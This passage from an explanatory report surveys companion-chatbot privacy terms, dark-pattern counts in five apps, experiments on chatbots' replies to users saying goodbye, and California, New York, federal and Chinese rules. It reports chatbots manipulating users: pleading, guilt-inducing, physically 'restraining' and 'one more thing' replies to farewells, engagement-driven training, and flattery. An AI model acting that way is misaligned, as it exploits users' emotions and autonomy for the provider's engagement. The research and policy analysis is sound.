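Zhan and colleagues did not compare romantic apps with other chatbots, so they could not tell whether the apps' romantic purpose explained these terms. Christakis (2026) provides much of that comparison in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* In February 2026, he examined the policies, help pages and settings screens of the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

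| Practice | Six romantic apps | Five general assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | All six allow it, and three offer a way to refuse | All five do it by default |
| Human review | The three Western apps allow authorised staff to read chats, and Maoxiang may use outside reviewers | All five allow it, and only Gemini warns users in the interface |
| Advertising | Replika and Maoxiang list marketing as a purpose, while most of the others do not mention it | OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and the others presented their chats as free of ads |
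| Sharing | All six share data with third parties, without detailed criteria for when | All five promise not to sell data, but reveal little about which vendors can read chats |

The similarities suggest that companion providers have mostly adopted the industry's usual rules. Those rules may be a poor fit for companion apps, because people tell them more, but they are not evidence that the providers set out to exploit intimacy.

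Some of the most important details were in the settings and help pages. At at least two of the assistants, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the user's opt-out from training for the entire conversation. Reactions in Replika likewise gave Luka a reason to copy part of a conversation. Another provider stores chats for five years instead of 30 days if users agree to training, unless they delete them. Reviewed chats can remain for up to three years after a user deletes them, and safety scores for up to seven.

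OpenAI tested advertising with adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. Personalisation was on by default, and if memory was also on, the system could use past chats and stored memories to choose ads.

Christakis found a lack of transparency rather than abuse. He proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health, with no training or advertising, strict limits on storage and human review, and encryption that restricts what the company's own staff can read. This would protect users better than another warning. But providers like Chai improve their products by training on conversations. They would lose much of their training data if many users chose this mode, so they have little reason to offer it voluntarily.

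### Users' worries from sign-up to exit

Azam, Karim and Das (2026) studied what users object to in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*. They searched 79 Reddit communities for words such as "privacy", "tracking" and "delete account" and collected 2,909 posts from November 2024 to November 2025. They used ChatGPT to help label the posts, and a researcher checked which were relevant.

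Users' complaints changed as they got to know a companion. At sign-up, they objected to uploading identity documents or a selfie, and to systems that wrongly flagged them as minors. Once they had confided in the chatbot, they began to see the chats as something like a diary and worried about who could read them. They tried to work out what the company was doing from contradictory signals, and often did not distinguish training from profiling or moderation. When they left, they struggled to delete their data or found that the chatbot still remembered things.

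The Italian authority faulted Replika for weak age checks, but stronger ones often require the documents that adults in these complaints are reluctant to hand over. The complaints also support Zhan and colleagues' point that people consent to the terms at registration, before they have formed any attachment or know how much they will disclose. A provider could ask for consent again after a few months, when users have a better idea of what they are agreeing to.

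Azam and colleagues searched for words about privacy, so they were bound to find people who worry about it, and their study cannot show how common such worries are. The posts also record what users believe about a provider, and those beliefs may be wrong.

### What a policy reveals about security

Policies are least informative about the risk of a leak. Grok promises only "commercially reasonable" protection. Replika lists encryption of data in transit, firewalls and limits on which staff have access, and the Chinese providers list encrypted storage. Nomi warns in its terms that transmissions "may be unencrypted", which would let someone on the same network read a message on its way to the server. That clause may be old standard wording, and the app may encrypt everything. A technically skilled user could check by inspecting their phone's traffic.

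Storage is much harder to check than encryption in transit. If a provider encrypts every message on its way to the server but an engineer sets up the database without a password, anyone who finds the database's address can copy the conversations in plain text. The provider's privacy policy would not reveal the mistake. Security researchers who scan the internet for open servers can find such errors, but only the provider's access logs, if it kept them, could show whether someone else had copied the data first.

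### Counting dark patterns in five apps

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested what apps show their users. The group, led from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, began with more than 130 apps and chose the five most used among those that simulate relationships and let people customise a character in detail: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

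In November 2025, a researcher followed the same script in each app on a factory-reset phone and recorded the screen. The script covered creating an account and a character, exploring the features, buying in-app currency and a subscription, and then going through the steps to cancel. The researcher also left the app alone for 4 and then 25 hours, as the script required, to see what notifications it would send. The whole team annotated the sign-up stage. For the later stages, two people annotated each app separately and then met to match their notes.

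The researchers counted 276 dark patterns, which they defined as interfaces that distort information or choices in ways that benefit the designer and disadvantage the user, whatever the designer intended. Of these, 87 involved information, such as claims that a character has "infinite" memory, and 100 involved choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". They put the remaining 89 in an open category for anything the other questions did not cover.

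| App | Dark patterns | Human-like presentation | Stereotypes and erotic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 53 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 59 | 18 | 33 |
| Nomi | 50 | 25 | 4 |
| Paradot | 51 | 58 | 13 |
| Replika | 63 | 51 | 2 |
| All five | 276 | 171 | 55 |

The totals count observations and do not measure how manipulative an app is. Annotators have more to count in an app with more screens, and the same button can appear on several of them. Of the 100 cases involving choices, 35 were on subscription pages or in ads for subscriptions. The difference between Replika's 63 and Nomi's 50 therefore means little. The annotators disagreed about 23 of the 276 cases. About half of these were in the open category, where they were often unsure whether something was a dark pattern or ordinary marketing.

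Individual examples are more persuasive than the totals. Paradot displayed a message that it was creating memories, then showed an offer to upgrade when the user tapped to see them. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign a level to the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels can unlock more "intimacy". Replika displays the character's diary of what it did while the user was away, and some entries seem designed to draw out personal disclosures. Linky prompted the user to turn off a VPN, a tool that hides a person's location and browsing from others. Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any others.

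Many people download a companion app because it seems human, and Rauh and colleagues found 171 cases of such human-like presentation. Most often the app or the character implied that it had feelings or desires, or could do physical things such as go out for coffee. Of the 171 cases, 67 were in the interface and 84 were in text the model had generated; the researchers could not separate the two in the other 20. Some reviewers in Google's app store praised such features and others found them disturbing, so the count measures how common human-like design is but not how much harm it does.

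Linky accounted for 33 of the 55 cases of stereotyping or erotic content, including most of the sexualised images. The researchers had registered as a man who wanted to talk to women. A different profile might have produced a different count, although such content had begun to appear before they stated a preference.

The group's July policy brief, the AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), goes further and treats the presence of known dark patterns as sufficient evidence that the designers intended to encourage spending, engagement and disclosure. The paper's definition deliberately excludes intent, so its count cannot support this claim by itself. The inference is still reasonable for a payment screen, because someone had to decide how large each button would be. It is weaker for generated text, because nobody at the company may have written the specific words. For example, when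 the tester told Nomi they were leaving for good, the character replied that it valued their friendship and would miss them deeply.

### What companions reply to "goodbye"

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who had earlier studied the grief of Replika users, and his colleagues examined such replies systematically. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, they chose this moment because users often say goodbye before they end a conversation, which gives the chatbot an opportunity to stop them.

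The researchers tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then the researchers sent a preset farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, using new accounts or fresh conversations. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, and the analysis included only the replies they agreed on.

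PolyBuzz responded manipulatively to 59% of users' farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. Flourish produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulating the user.

Some reports give 43%, a figure from an earlier version of the paper. That version may have left Chai out of the average. The other four apps produced 347 manipulative replies out of 800, or 43.4%, compared with 374 out of 1,000, or 37.4%, for all five, though the match with the earlier figure could be a coincidence. By September 2025, Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) already gave the share as more than 37%.

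Chai's low figure is surprising, because the company had trained its chatbot to prolong conversations. Training for engagement evidently does not always lead a chatbot to resist when users say goodbye. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users write many of the characters on such platforms, so some of the possessive replies may reflect how a user chose to write the character.

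To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and the person could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the results alongside the share of manipulative replies in the six-app test that used each tactic.

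| Tactic | Example from the experiments | Share of manipulative replies | Average messages after goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
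| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. In a further 3% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot ignored the goodbye, but the researchers did not test this behaviour in the experiments.

The widely reported "14-fold" increase comes from the fear-of-missing-out condition, where the average number of messages people sent after saying goodbye rose from 0.23 to 3.60. The increase is so large partly because people in the neutral group sent almost nothing. The same tactic kept people for about 98 seconds instead of 16.

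Much of the extra conversation consisted of people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 chats in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell, and found that about three quarters repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, and one told the chatbot, "You have been more than enough". Everyone who had been promised "one more thing" expressed curiosity. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, those who received that promise reported more curiosity than those who received a neutral goodbye, but about as much enjoyment, so greater enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Whether they had chatted for 5 or 15 minutes made no difference.

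The ratings come close to measuring trust, although the researchers did not ask about it directly. People who read the pleading or restraining reply were much more likely than the neutral group to say they would quit the app and warn others about it, and more inclined to hold the company legally liable. The promise of one more thing had no significant effect on any of these ratings, although people still considered it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A provider that relied on complaints and cancellations to detect manipulation could therefore remove the clumsy tactics and keep the most effective one. The HBS AI Institute adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive manipulative intent, so warning users might help.

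The participants were paid and had no history with the chatbot. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might feel guiltier about leaving, or might have learned to ignore messages urging them to stay. The experiments show that one such message can keep a person chatting for another minute or so, but not whether hundreds of them change how a person lives.

### Which records would answer the remaining questions

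Researchers cannot tell from a transcript which part of the system makes a companion discourage users from leaving. A provider could find out quickly by sending the same thousand farewells to each version of the system, from the base model to the finished product. If the behaviour appeared only after the provider added a reward model for engagement, that would identify the cause. Proving intent would require internal messages and product test results, which could show whether staff noticed the effect and chose to keep it.

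To find out what a provider does with conversations, an outsider could put a very unusual invented sentence in a chat, then try months later to get the chatbot to repeat it to another account. If the chatbot repeated it, the provider had probably trained on the chat or exposed it in some other way. A failure to repeat it would be inconclusive, because models do not reproduce most of the text they learn from. An auditor with access to the training files could search them for the sentence. Checking whether the provider had deleted a chat as promised would also require searching backups and any copies held by reviewers or outside model suppliers.

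Only Grok, of the six romantic platforms, keeps an archive of earlier terms, so changes to the platforms' terms are difficult to track. According to the AI Accountability Lab, Replika stated in its 2023 terms that it hosted and trained its own models, but by March 2026 it had disclosed that it also used other companies' models. Users' messages may therefore now reach a company that researchers had no reason to consider in earlier studies of Replika.

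The lab also reads Replika's current policy as treating AI training as necessary for its contract with users. In 2023, Luka had relied on legitimate interest instead. A contract basis does not carry the same right to object, so the change could leave European users with less control even if the system itself stayed the same. Only a dated record of the models, instructions and training sets Luka has used would show whether the system changed.

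An auditor would also need to draw the sample of conversations independently, since a provider could otherwise supply only conversations with its best-behaved characters. Linking usage records to surveys of consenting users over several months could show whether people who encounter these tactics every night sleep less or see fewer friends.

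## California's companion chatbot law and the dispute over independent audits

SB 243, California's 2025 bill on companion chatbots, would have required providers to submit to independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement about a week before the final votes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A second law, SB 1119, which he signed in September 2026, restores the requirement for chatbots that children use, but the first audits are not due until 2029.

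### Which chatbots SB 243 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Signs of this capability include humanlike features and the ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions. The word "capable" extends the definition to chatbots not designed or sold as companions. The law exempts certain business tools, game characters and smart speakers.

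| Product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | Yes | It is built to sustain a relationship |
| A general assistant such as ChatGPT | Probably | People form relationships with it, and the exemption for business tools applies only to bots with no other use |
| A blacksmith in a fantasy game who can discuss only swords and quests | No | The exemption for game characters applies |
| The same blacksmith, if he can also discuss a player's divorce | Possibly | He loses the exemption, but must still meet the main definition |

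General assistants caused the most argument. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview is meeting someone's social needs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) that a mock interview would not normally be a core social relationship, but that people form intense attachments to general assistants, citing a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT. The committee was right to include such assistants, as the protests over GPT-4o's removal soon showed, but the phrase "social needs" still leaves unclear which uses the law covers.

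Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group that had supported the bill, complained about the late exemptions for games and smart speakers. The exemptions are narrower than the group implied, since a speaker loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship or gives replies likely to provoke an emotional response.

### What providers have to do

A provider must tell users that its chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI companion already knows the chatbot is artificial, so the provider may not have to notify adult users. A notice also would not necessarily stop people from becoming attached to the chatbot.

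The law imposes additional duties when the provider knows a user is a minor. The provider must tell the minor they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. This last rule does not clearly cover written romantic role-play, so much of what Meta's leaked standards allowed might have been lawful under it. A child who enters a false date of birth may never trigger any of these duties, because they depend on what the provider knows.

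A provider may not let its chatbot talk to users of any age unless it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the provider must publish the protocol's details online.

From 1 July 2027, providers must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issued. The office will publish the data. The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two providers each receive 10,000 messages expressing suicidal thoughts, and one provider's filter catches 9,000 of them while the other's catches 3,000. The second provider will report a third as many referrals and may look safer, although it missed 7,000 messages. An earlier version of the bill would have required providers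 to count how often the chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide, but the final law does not.

Anyone who suffers an injury because a provider breaks the law can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. TechNet objected that a glitch in the three-hour reminder could expose a company to lawsuits. The requirement to show an injury should stop most claims about a single missed reminder, but it will also make it hard to sue over a defective suicide protocol before someone is harmed.

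### What happens to stored conversations

SB 243 bars providers from including personal information in their annual reports but sets no other rules for stored conversations. A provider can keep Mina's messages for ten years, train a reward model on them, and still comply with the law.

Users have to rely on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies mainly to larger businesses. It lets people see, correct and delete their personal information, and tell a business not to sell it or share it for targeted advertising. Unlike European law, the act does not generally require a company to have a legal basis for each use of data. A provider can normally train on conversations if it has disclosed this purpose and the use fits what people would expect.

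Another 2026 law, SB 923, extends the right to deletion from information a business collected directly from a consumer to information it has collected about them, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). If Mina's sister asked a chatbot for advice about her, Mina would have a stronger claim to have those details deleted. The provider's own inference that she "has few friends" is a harder case, because the provider produced that note itself.

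### How the audit clause disappeared

According to a comparison by the bill-tracking service Legiplex, early 2025 versions of SB 243 already required providers to submit to regular third-party audits of their compliance. The 3 July version specified that the auditor must be independent and that the provider must publish a high-level summary of the results free of charge.

On 4 September, amendments removed the audit requirement. An Assembly analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), describes the change as replacing audits with self-reporting and notes that the amendments lost the bill some support. Tech Oversight withdrew its backing partly because the audits were removed. The Assembly passed the bill on 10 September by 59 votes to 1.

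The final law also lacks the July version's requirement that providers take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. That rule might have forced a company like Chai to reconsider its training method. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025) records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the rule as a restriction on speech. The group doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting what all adults could experience.

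The dropped audit clause was weaker than its supporters sometimes imply. As the committee described it in July, it required "regular" audits without specifying how often they would happen or what the auditor could inspect. An auditor could have confirmed that a company had a suicide protocol without testing it on a realistic conversation.

### The arguments about audits

Supporters of independent audits wanted evidence beyond the company's word. The Assembly committee wrote that audits ensure companies "aren't grading their own homework". Two cases support this argument. Inspectors found ways around age checks that Replika's maker, Luka, had described as complete, and OpenAI's own tests missed the flattery in a GPT-4o update it was about to release.

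TechNet and its allies argued that audits would add significant cost for general assistants without reducing risk much. The committee answered that the big developers already detect suicidal messages and probably count them. This is a good answer about the cost of reporting, but an audit costs more than publishing an existing count because someone has to check it. The committee's analysis *AB 2023* reports that the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, raised a similar objection in 2026 to a bill matching SB 1119. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego thought the same bill was too weak.

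Another objection is that nobody has agreed what a good audit involves. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed California's 2026 laws on AI auditors because national and international standards were still developing. The objection is stronger for some rules than for others. An auditor needs no new standard to check whether a crisis number appears on the screen, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to rely on it for emotional support.

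Companies also worry about trade secrets, while users may not want another stranger reading their conversations. Restricting what the auditor can see or publish addresses both concerns, but it makes the audit less useful to everyone else.

A company that pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next time. Rules against paying for a favourable result don't remove the auditor's interest in repeat business. The state could instead assign auditors from a list and charge the company, but none of the California texts requires this.

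### The vetoed bill and the ballot proposal

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots. It would have barred providers from offering a chatbot to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm, holding sexual conversations, flattering users excessively and putting engagement ahead of the bill's safety rules. The Assembly's analysis, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), mentions no audit in the bill's final version, so providers would have had to judge for themselves what their chatbots were capable of.

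Newsom feared that the bill's broad restrictions could amount to a total ban for minors. Language models can produce almost any kind of text under some conditions, so a cautious company might well have barred minors altogether. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed its defeat on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign.

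Three months later, Common Sense Media joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). It brought back audits, which would be annual and paid for by the provider. The state's attorney general would set rules on auditors' independence and expertise and receive the full reports in confidence. The public would get short summaries and an annual overview of the industry, and approved researchers could apply for anonymised data.

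Under the proposal, auditors would have tested chatbots through controlled accounts and could not have required access to users' real conversations. For evidence from actual use, they would have relied on de-identified and aggregated data. This would have protected children's privacy, and a test account can reveal whether a chatbot flirts with someone who claims to be 13. But auditors could not have checked the de-identified text against the original chats to see whether de-identification had worked, or observed how a chatbot treats a child who has confided in it for a year. These limits would have applied to audits of OpenAI itself.

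### What SB 1119 will require

SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, repeats some of the ballot measure's wording, including its rule against purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lets providers either determine users' ages or apply its main child protections to everyone. From 1 July 2027, children's accounts must by default have no memory of earlier conversations, no push notifications, and limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. Children aged 16 or older can also resume stored conversations if the provider does not use them to build a lasting profile.

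The law also requires providers to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks, claiming a special understanding of the child or using disproportionate praise. These rules cover several of the manipulative farewells that researchers found in companion apps, but only when the user is a child.

Unlike SB 243, the new law directly limits how providers use conversations. A provider may not sell a child's personal information, or use it except as necessary to provide the service, protect safety and comply with the law. Training a reward model on children's chats to make them talk longer would be hard to justify under this rule. A provider might argue that training helps "maintain" the product, and the text leaves unclear how much that word covers. If a conversation shows serious self-harm or an imminent risk of it, the provider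 must keep the record for at least three years, which could help a family prove what happened.

An auditor must describe how the provider complies with the rules on both replies and data. To describe compliance in model training well, the auditor would need to know which conversations the provider used. The law grants access to all documentation "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but does not specify whether that includes chat logs, reward models or training sets. The provider can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

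The audit rules became weaker as the bill advanced. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* describes annual audits. A later fiscal analysis, also titled *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, describes a bill under which the attorney general would set standards for auditors and create a process for researchers. The final law requires an audit by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that, and another before any major change that increases the risk to children. It contains no process for researchers.

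The law also exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. This addresses the start-ups' complaint about cost, but it also exempts most companies that specialise in companion chatbots. Chai, for example, reports revenue far below the threshold. Providers of any size that admit only adults are also exempt. The first audits will therefore mostly cover large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the law will not require audits of how chatbots treat lonely adults.

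### Who may audit and who reads the report

SB 1119 has two versions of its audit section, and which one takes effect depends on another bill, AB 1405. Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, so the version that relies on it should apply. That version omits several safeguards in the other, including a ban on tying the auditor's pay to the result and a requirement that the lead auditor certify the findings under penalty of perjury.

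AB 1405 is meant to set such rules for all AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that day only registered auditors may perform audits required by state law. They must avoid interests that could impair their independence and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft had banned auditors from moving to a company for a year after auditing it. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

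The first child safety audits under SB 1119 are due by the same day as AB 1405's auditor register, so a provider could complete its audit in 2028 with an unregistered auditor. SB 1119 would still require that auditor to be independent, but AB 1405's detailed rules apply to registered auditors.

The schemes differ mainly in what they let other people learn.

| | SB 243, July 2025 version | Ballot proposal, January 2026 | SB 1119 with AB 1405 |
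|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Not specified, presumably the provider | Presumably the provider, under the attorney general's eligibility rules | The provider, from the state register once it is in force |
| What the auditor may see | Not specified | Test accounts and de-identified or aggregated evidence, but no access to users' chats for testing | All documentation reasonably necessary, under the provider's security rules |
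| Who reads the result | The public, in summary | The attorney general in full, the public in summary | The attorney general and the public in summary, with the full report available to the attorney general for cause |
| What follows a failure | Injured users could sue over violations | Court orders and penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if wilful | Court orders and penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional |

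Under SB 1119, the provider writes the summary that the attorney general receives. A company officer must confirm that it is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general needs a reason to request the full report, and a provider that leaves an embarrassing finding out of the summary also removes the most obvious reason. The ballot proposal would have avoided this problem by sending the attorney general the full report automatically.

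A bad audit report does not by itself take a chatbot off the market, and the law sets no deadline for fixing what the auditor found. Prosecutors would have to bring a case. If an audit revealed that a provider had negligently left memory switched on for 40,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. Children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting for them, can also sue, but only over certain rules on design and replies. They cannot use SB 1119 to sue over a missing audit or the misuse of their conversations.

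### What applies in December 2026

As of December 2026, SB 243 is in force except for its annual reporting requirement, which starts in July 2027. Neither law yet requires any provider to have its companion chatbot audited.

The change from SB 243 to SB 1119 may leave a gap in the first half of 2027. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors but sets no date for the deletion. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the old duties would end then, while their replacements begin on 1 July. In between, neither law would require providers to remind a child to take a break, though the suicide protocol and the general disclosure rule would still apply. This looks more like a drafting mistake than a deliberate choice, and the legislature could correct it.

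### New York, other states and federal law

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, before California's. Like California's, it requires a protocol for handling suicidal talk, but providers must tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours in a long one. The law does not require an audit. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

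AB 1064 used New York's definition of a companion chatbot. According to the Assembly's analysis, a system meets that definition only if it remembers the user's information to personalise the relationship, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition is narrower than SB 243's. An assistant that Mina talked to every night, and that asked about her feelings only when she raised them, might be covered by California's law but not New York's.

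California's SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which provide outside checks on AI. WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia, although Newsom's office called SB 813 and AB 1405 the first safeguards of their kind in the nation. OpenAI supported both bills while urging Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements.

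Federal law could override some of these rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and asked for a proposed national law that would displace them. He exempted child safety laws from that proposal, an exemption that helps SB 1119 more than the parts of SB 243 that protect adults. WilmerHale reports that heads of leading AI companies met Trump in September 2026 to endorse a federal approach based on self-regulation. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would instead ban AI companions for minors and require age verification, whereas California allows children to use them within limits.

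### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

The Federal Trade Commission can already demand internal information from companies to study an industry, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. On 11 September 2025, it used this power to order Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots.

The commission asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they use or share personal information from conversations. It also asked how they test for harm, particularly to children, before and after release, and how they enforce their own age limits. These questions cover much of what outside researchers cannot determine from transcripts. For example, Meta's answer on character approval could show how its staff came to accept romantic conversations with children.

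Such a study gives the commission more access than an auditor would have under SB 1119, and the companies do not choose who reads their answers. But it happens only once, relies largely on what the companies report, and can take years. The commission ordered a similar study of social media and video services in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029, by which time Character.AI may have had a new owner for more than two years.

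## China's rules for human-like chatbots

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Human-like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026 and require providers of companion chatbots to assess their services and report to the government. The first audits under California's new child safety law, by comparison, are not due until 2029. The Chinese measures regulate both what a provider may do with conversations and how its chatbot behaves. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued them on 10 April with four other government departments, according to Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. The law firm City-Yuwa translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

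The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public in China sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants, study aids and research tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures are unlikely to apply to providers abroad, because the text does not mention such providers.

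### Changes from the draft

The regulator published a draft for comment on 27 December 2025 (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025). Compared with the draft, the final text has stricter rules about children but is more lenient towards providers in several other respects.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction, with named exemptions |
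| Training on conversations | Separate consent for any conversation data | Separate consent only for conversation data that are sensitive personal information |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives for any minor |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | No such ban |
| Talk of suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes, but a human need not take over |
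| Monitoring | The provider assesses users' emotions and dependence | The provider identifies safety risks and responds to distress or dependence it discovers |
| Users with serious safety problems | The provider reports to the authorities | No such duty |
| Fines under the measures themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

The revision dropped the duty to report users to the authorities, which was one of the draft's most intrusive provisions. But it also weakened users' protection against having their messages used for training, which in the draft would have covered every message.

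### What providers may do with conversations

A provider needs a user's separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information from conversations, unless another law allows it. Separate consent means agreement to that particular use, so a clause like Scatter Lab's "by logging in, you agree" would not be enough. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 defines sensitive information as data whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property, including data on health and religious belief and all data about children under 14.

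If a user writes, "My antidepressants make me sleepy", the provider must ask for consent before training on the message. "I can't face work tomorrow" is harder to classify, and many providers would probably treat it as ordinary data. To train only on ordinary messages, a provider would first have to analyse every message and remove the sensitive ones. The draft rules would have avoided this sorting by requiring providers to ask all users for consent.

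Providers may not give conversation data to third parties without clear consent or another legal ground. They must encrypt the data, control access to it, and let users copy and delete their chats. The measures do not specify whether deletion covers inferences the provider has recorded about a user, and they do not affect models already trained. Providers must also keep network logs as other laws require.

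A provider needs a parent's or guardian's consent to process any personal information about a child under 14. It must also audit its handling of all minors' data, either itself or through a specialist. The draft required these audits every year and gave guardians the right to have a child's chats deleted. The final text includes neither provision, although other Chinese law may still provide for them.

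### How the chatbot has to behave

The measures ban chatbots from encouraging or glorifying suicide, verbally abusing users, or drawing out their private information. The last ban could cause problems for any companion that asks about a user's life, because the measures do not distinguish a friendly question from an attempt to extract data.

Providers may not "excessively cater" to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships. It is unclear from the wording whether a regulator has to prove all three. If so, a provider could defend a flattering chatbot by arguing that its users still see their friends. A separate article is easier to apply to the company's decisions because it prohibits providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Internal documents like Chai's plan to increase "screentime"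 could be evidence of such a goal.

The provider must make clear that users are talking to AI, and show a conspicuous reminder if it discovers signs of excessive dependence. It must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins lists the two-hour reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but the text of the rules applies it to all users. California's three-hour reminder applies only to users known to be minors.

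When a user asks to leave, by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly, and the provider may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. It would therefore be hard to defend a chatbot in China that answers a goodbye with "I want to say one more thing", the reply that was most effective at keeping users talking in De Freitas's experiments.

The rules require more of the provider as the danger to the user increases. If the provider discovers that a user is experiencing extreme emotions, the chatbot must calm the user and encourage them to seek help. If a user clearly shows that they are harming themselves or attempting suicide, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

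### A service with two million users

Suppose a companion app called Lantern, based in Hangzhou, has two million registered users, including Mina. The table lists what its provider must do.

| Event | Lantern's duty |
|---|---|
| It launches the app or adds a companion feature | Assess its security and send the report to the provincial internet regulator |
| It reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users | Assess its security and report |
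| A 13-year-old signs up | Obtain a parent's consent, switch to a mode for minors and offer no virtual partner or relative |
| Mina chats from 9 p.m. until 1.15 a.m. | Remind her of the time after 11 p.m. and again after 1 a.m. |
| She types "goodbye" | Stop promptly |
| She writes that she has taken an overdose | Help her and contact her emergency contact |
| It discontinues her character's service | Tell her beforehand, or publish a notice promptly if it cannot |

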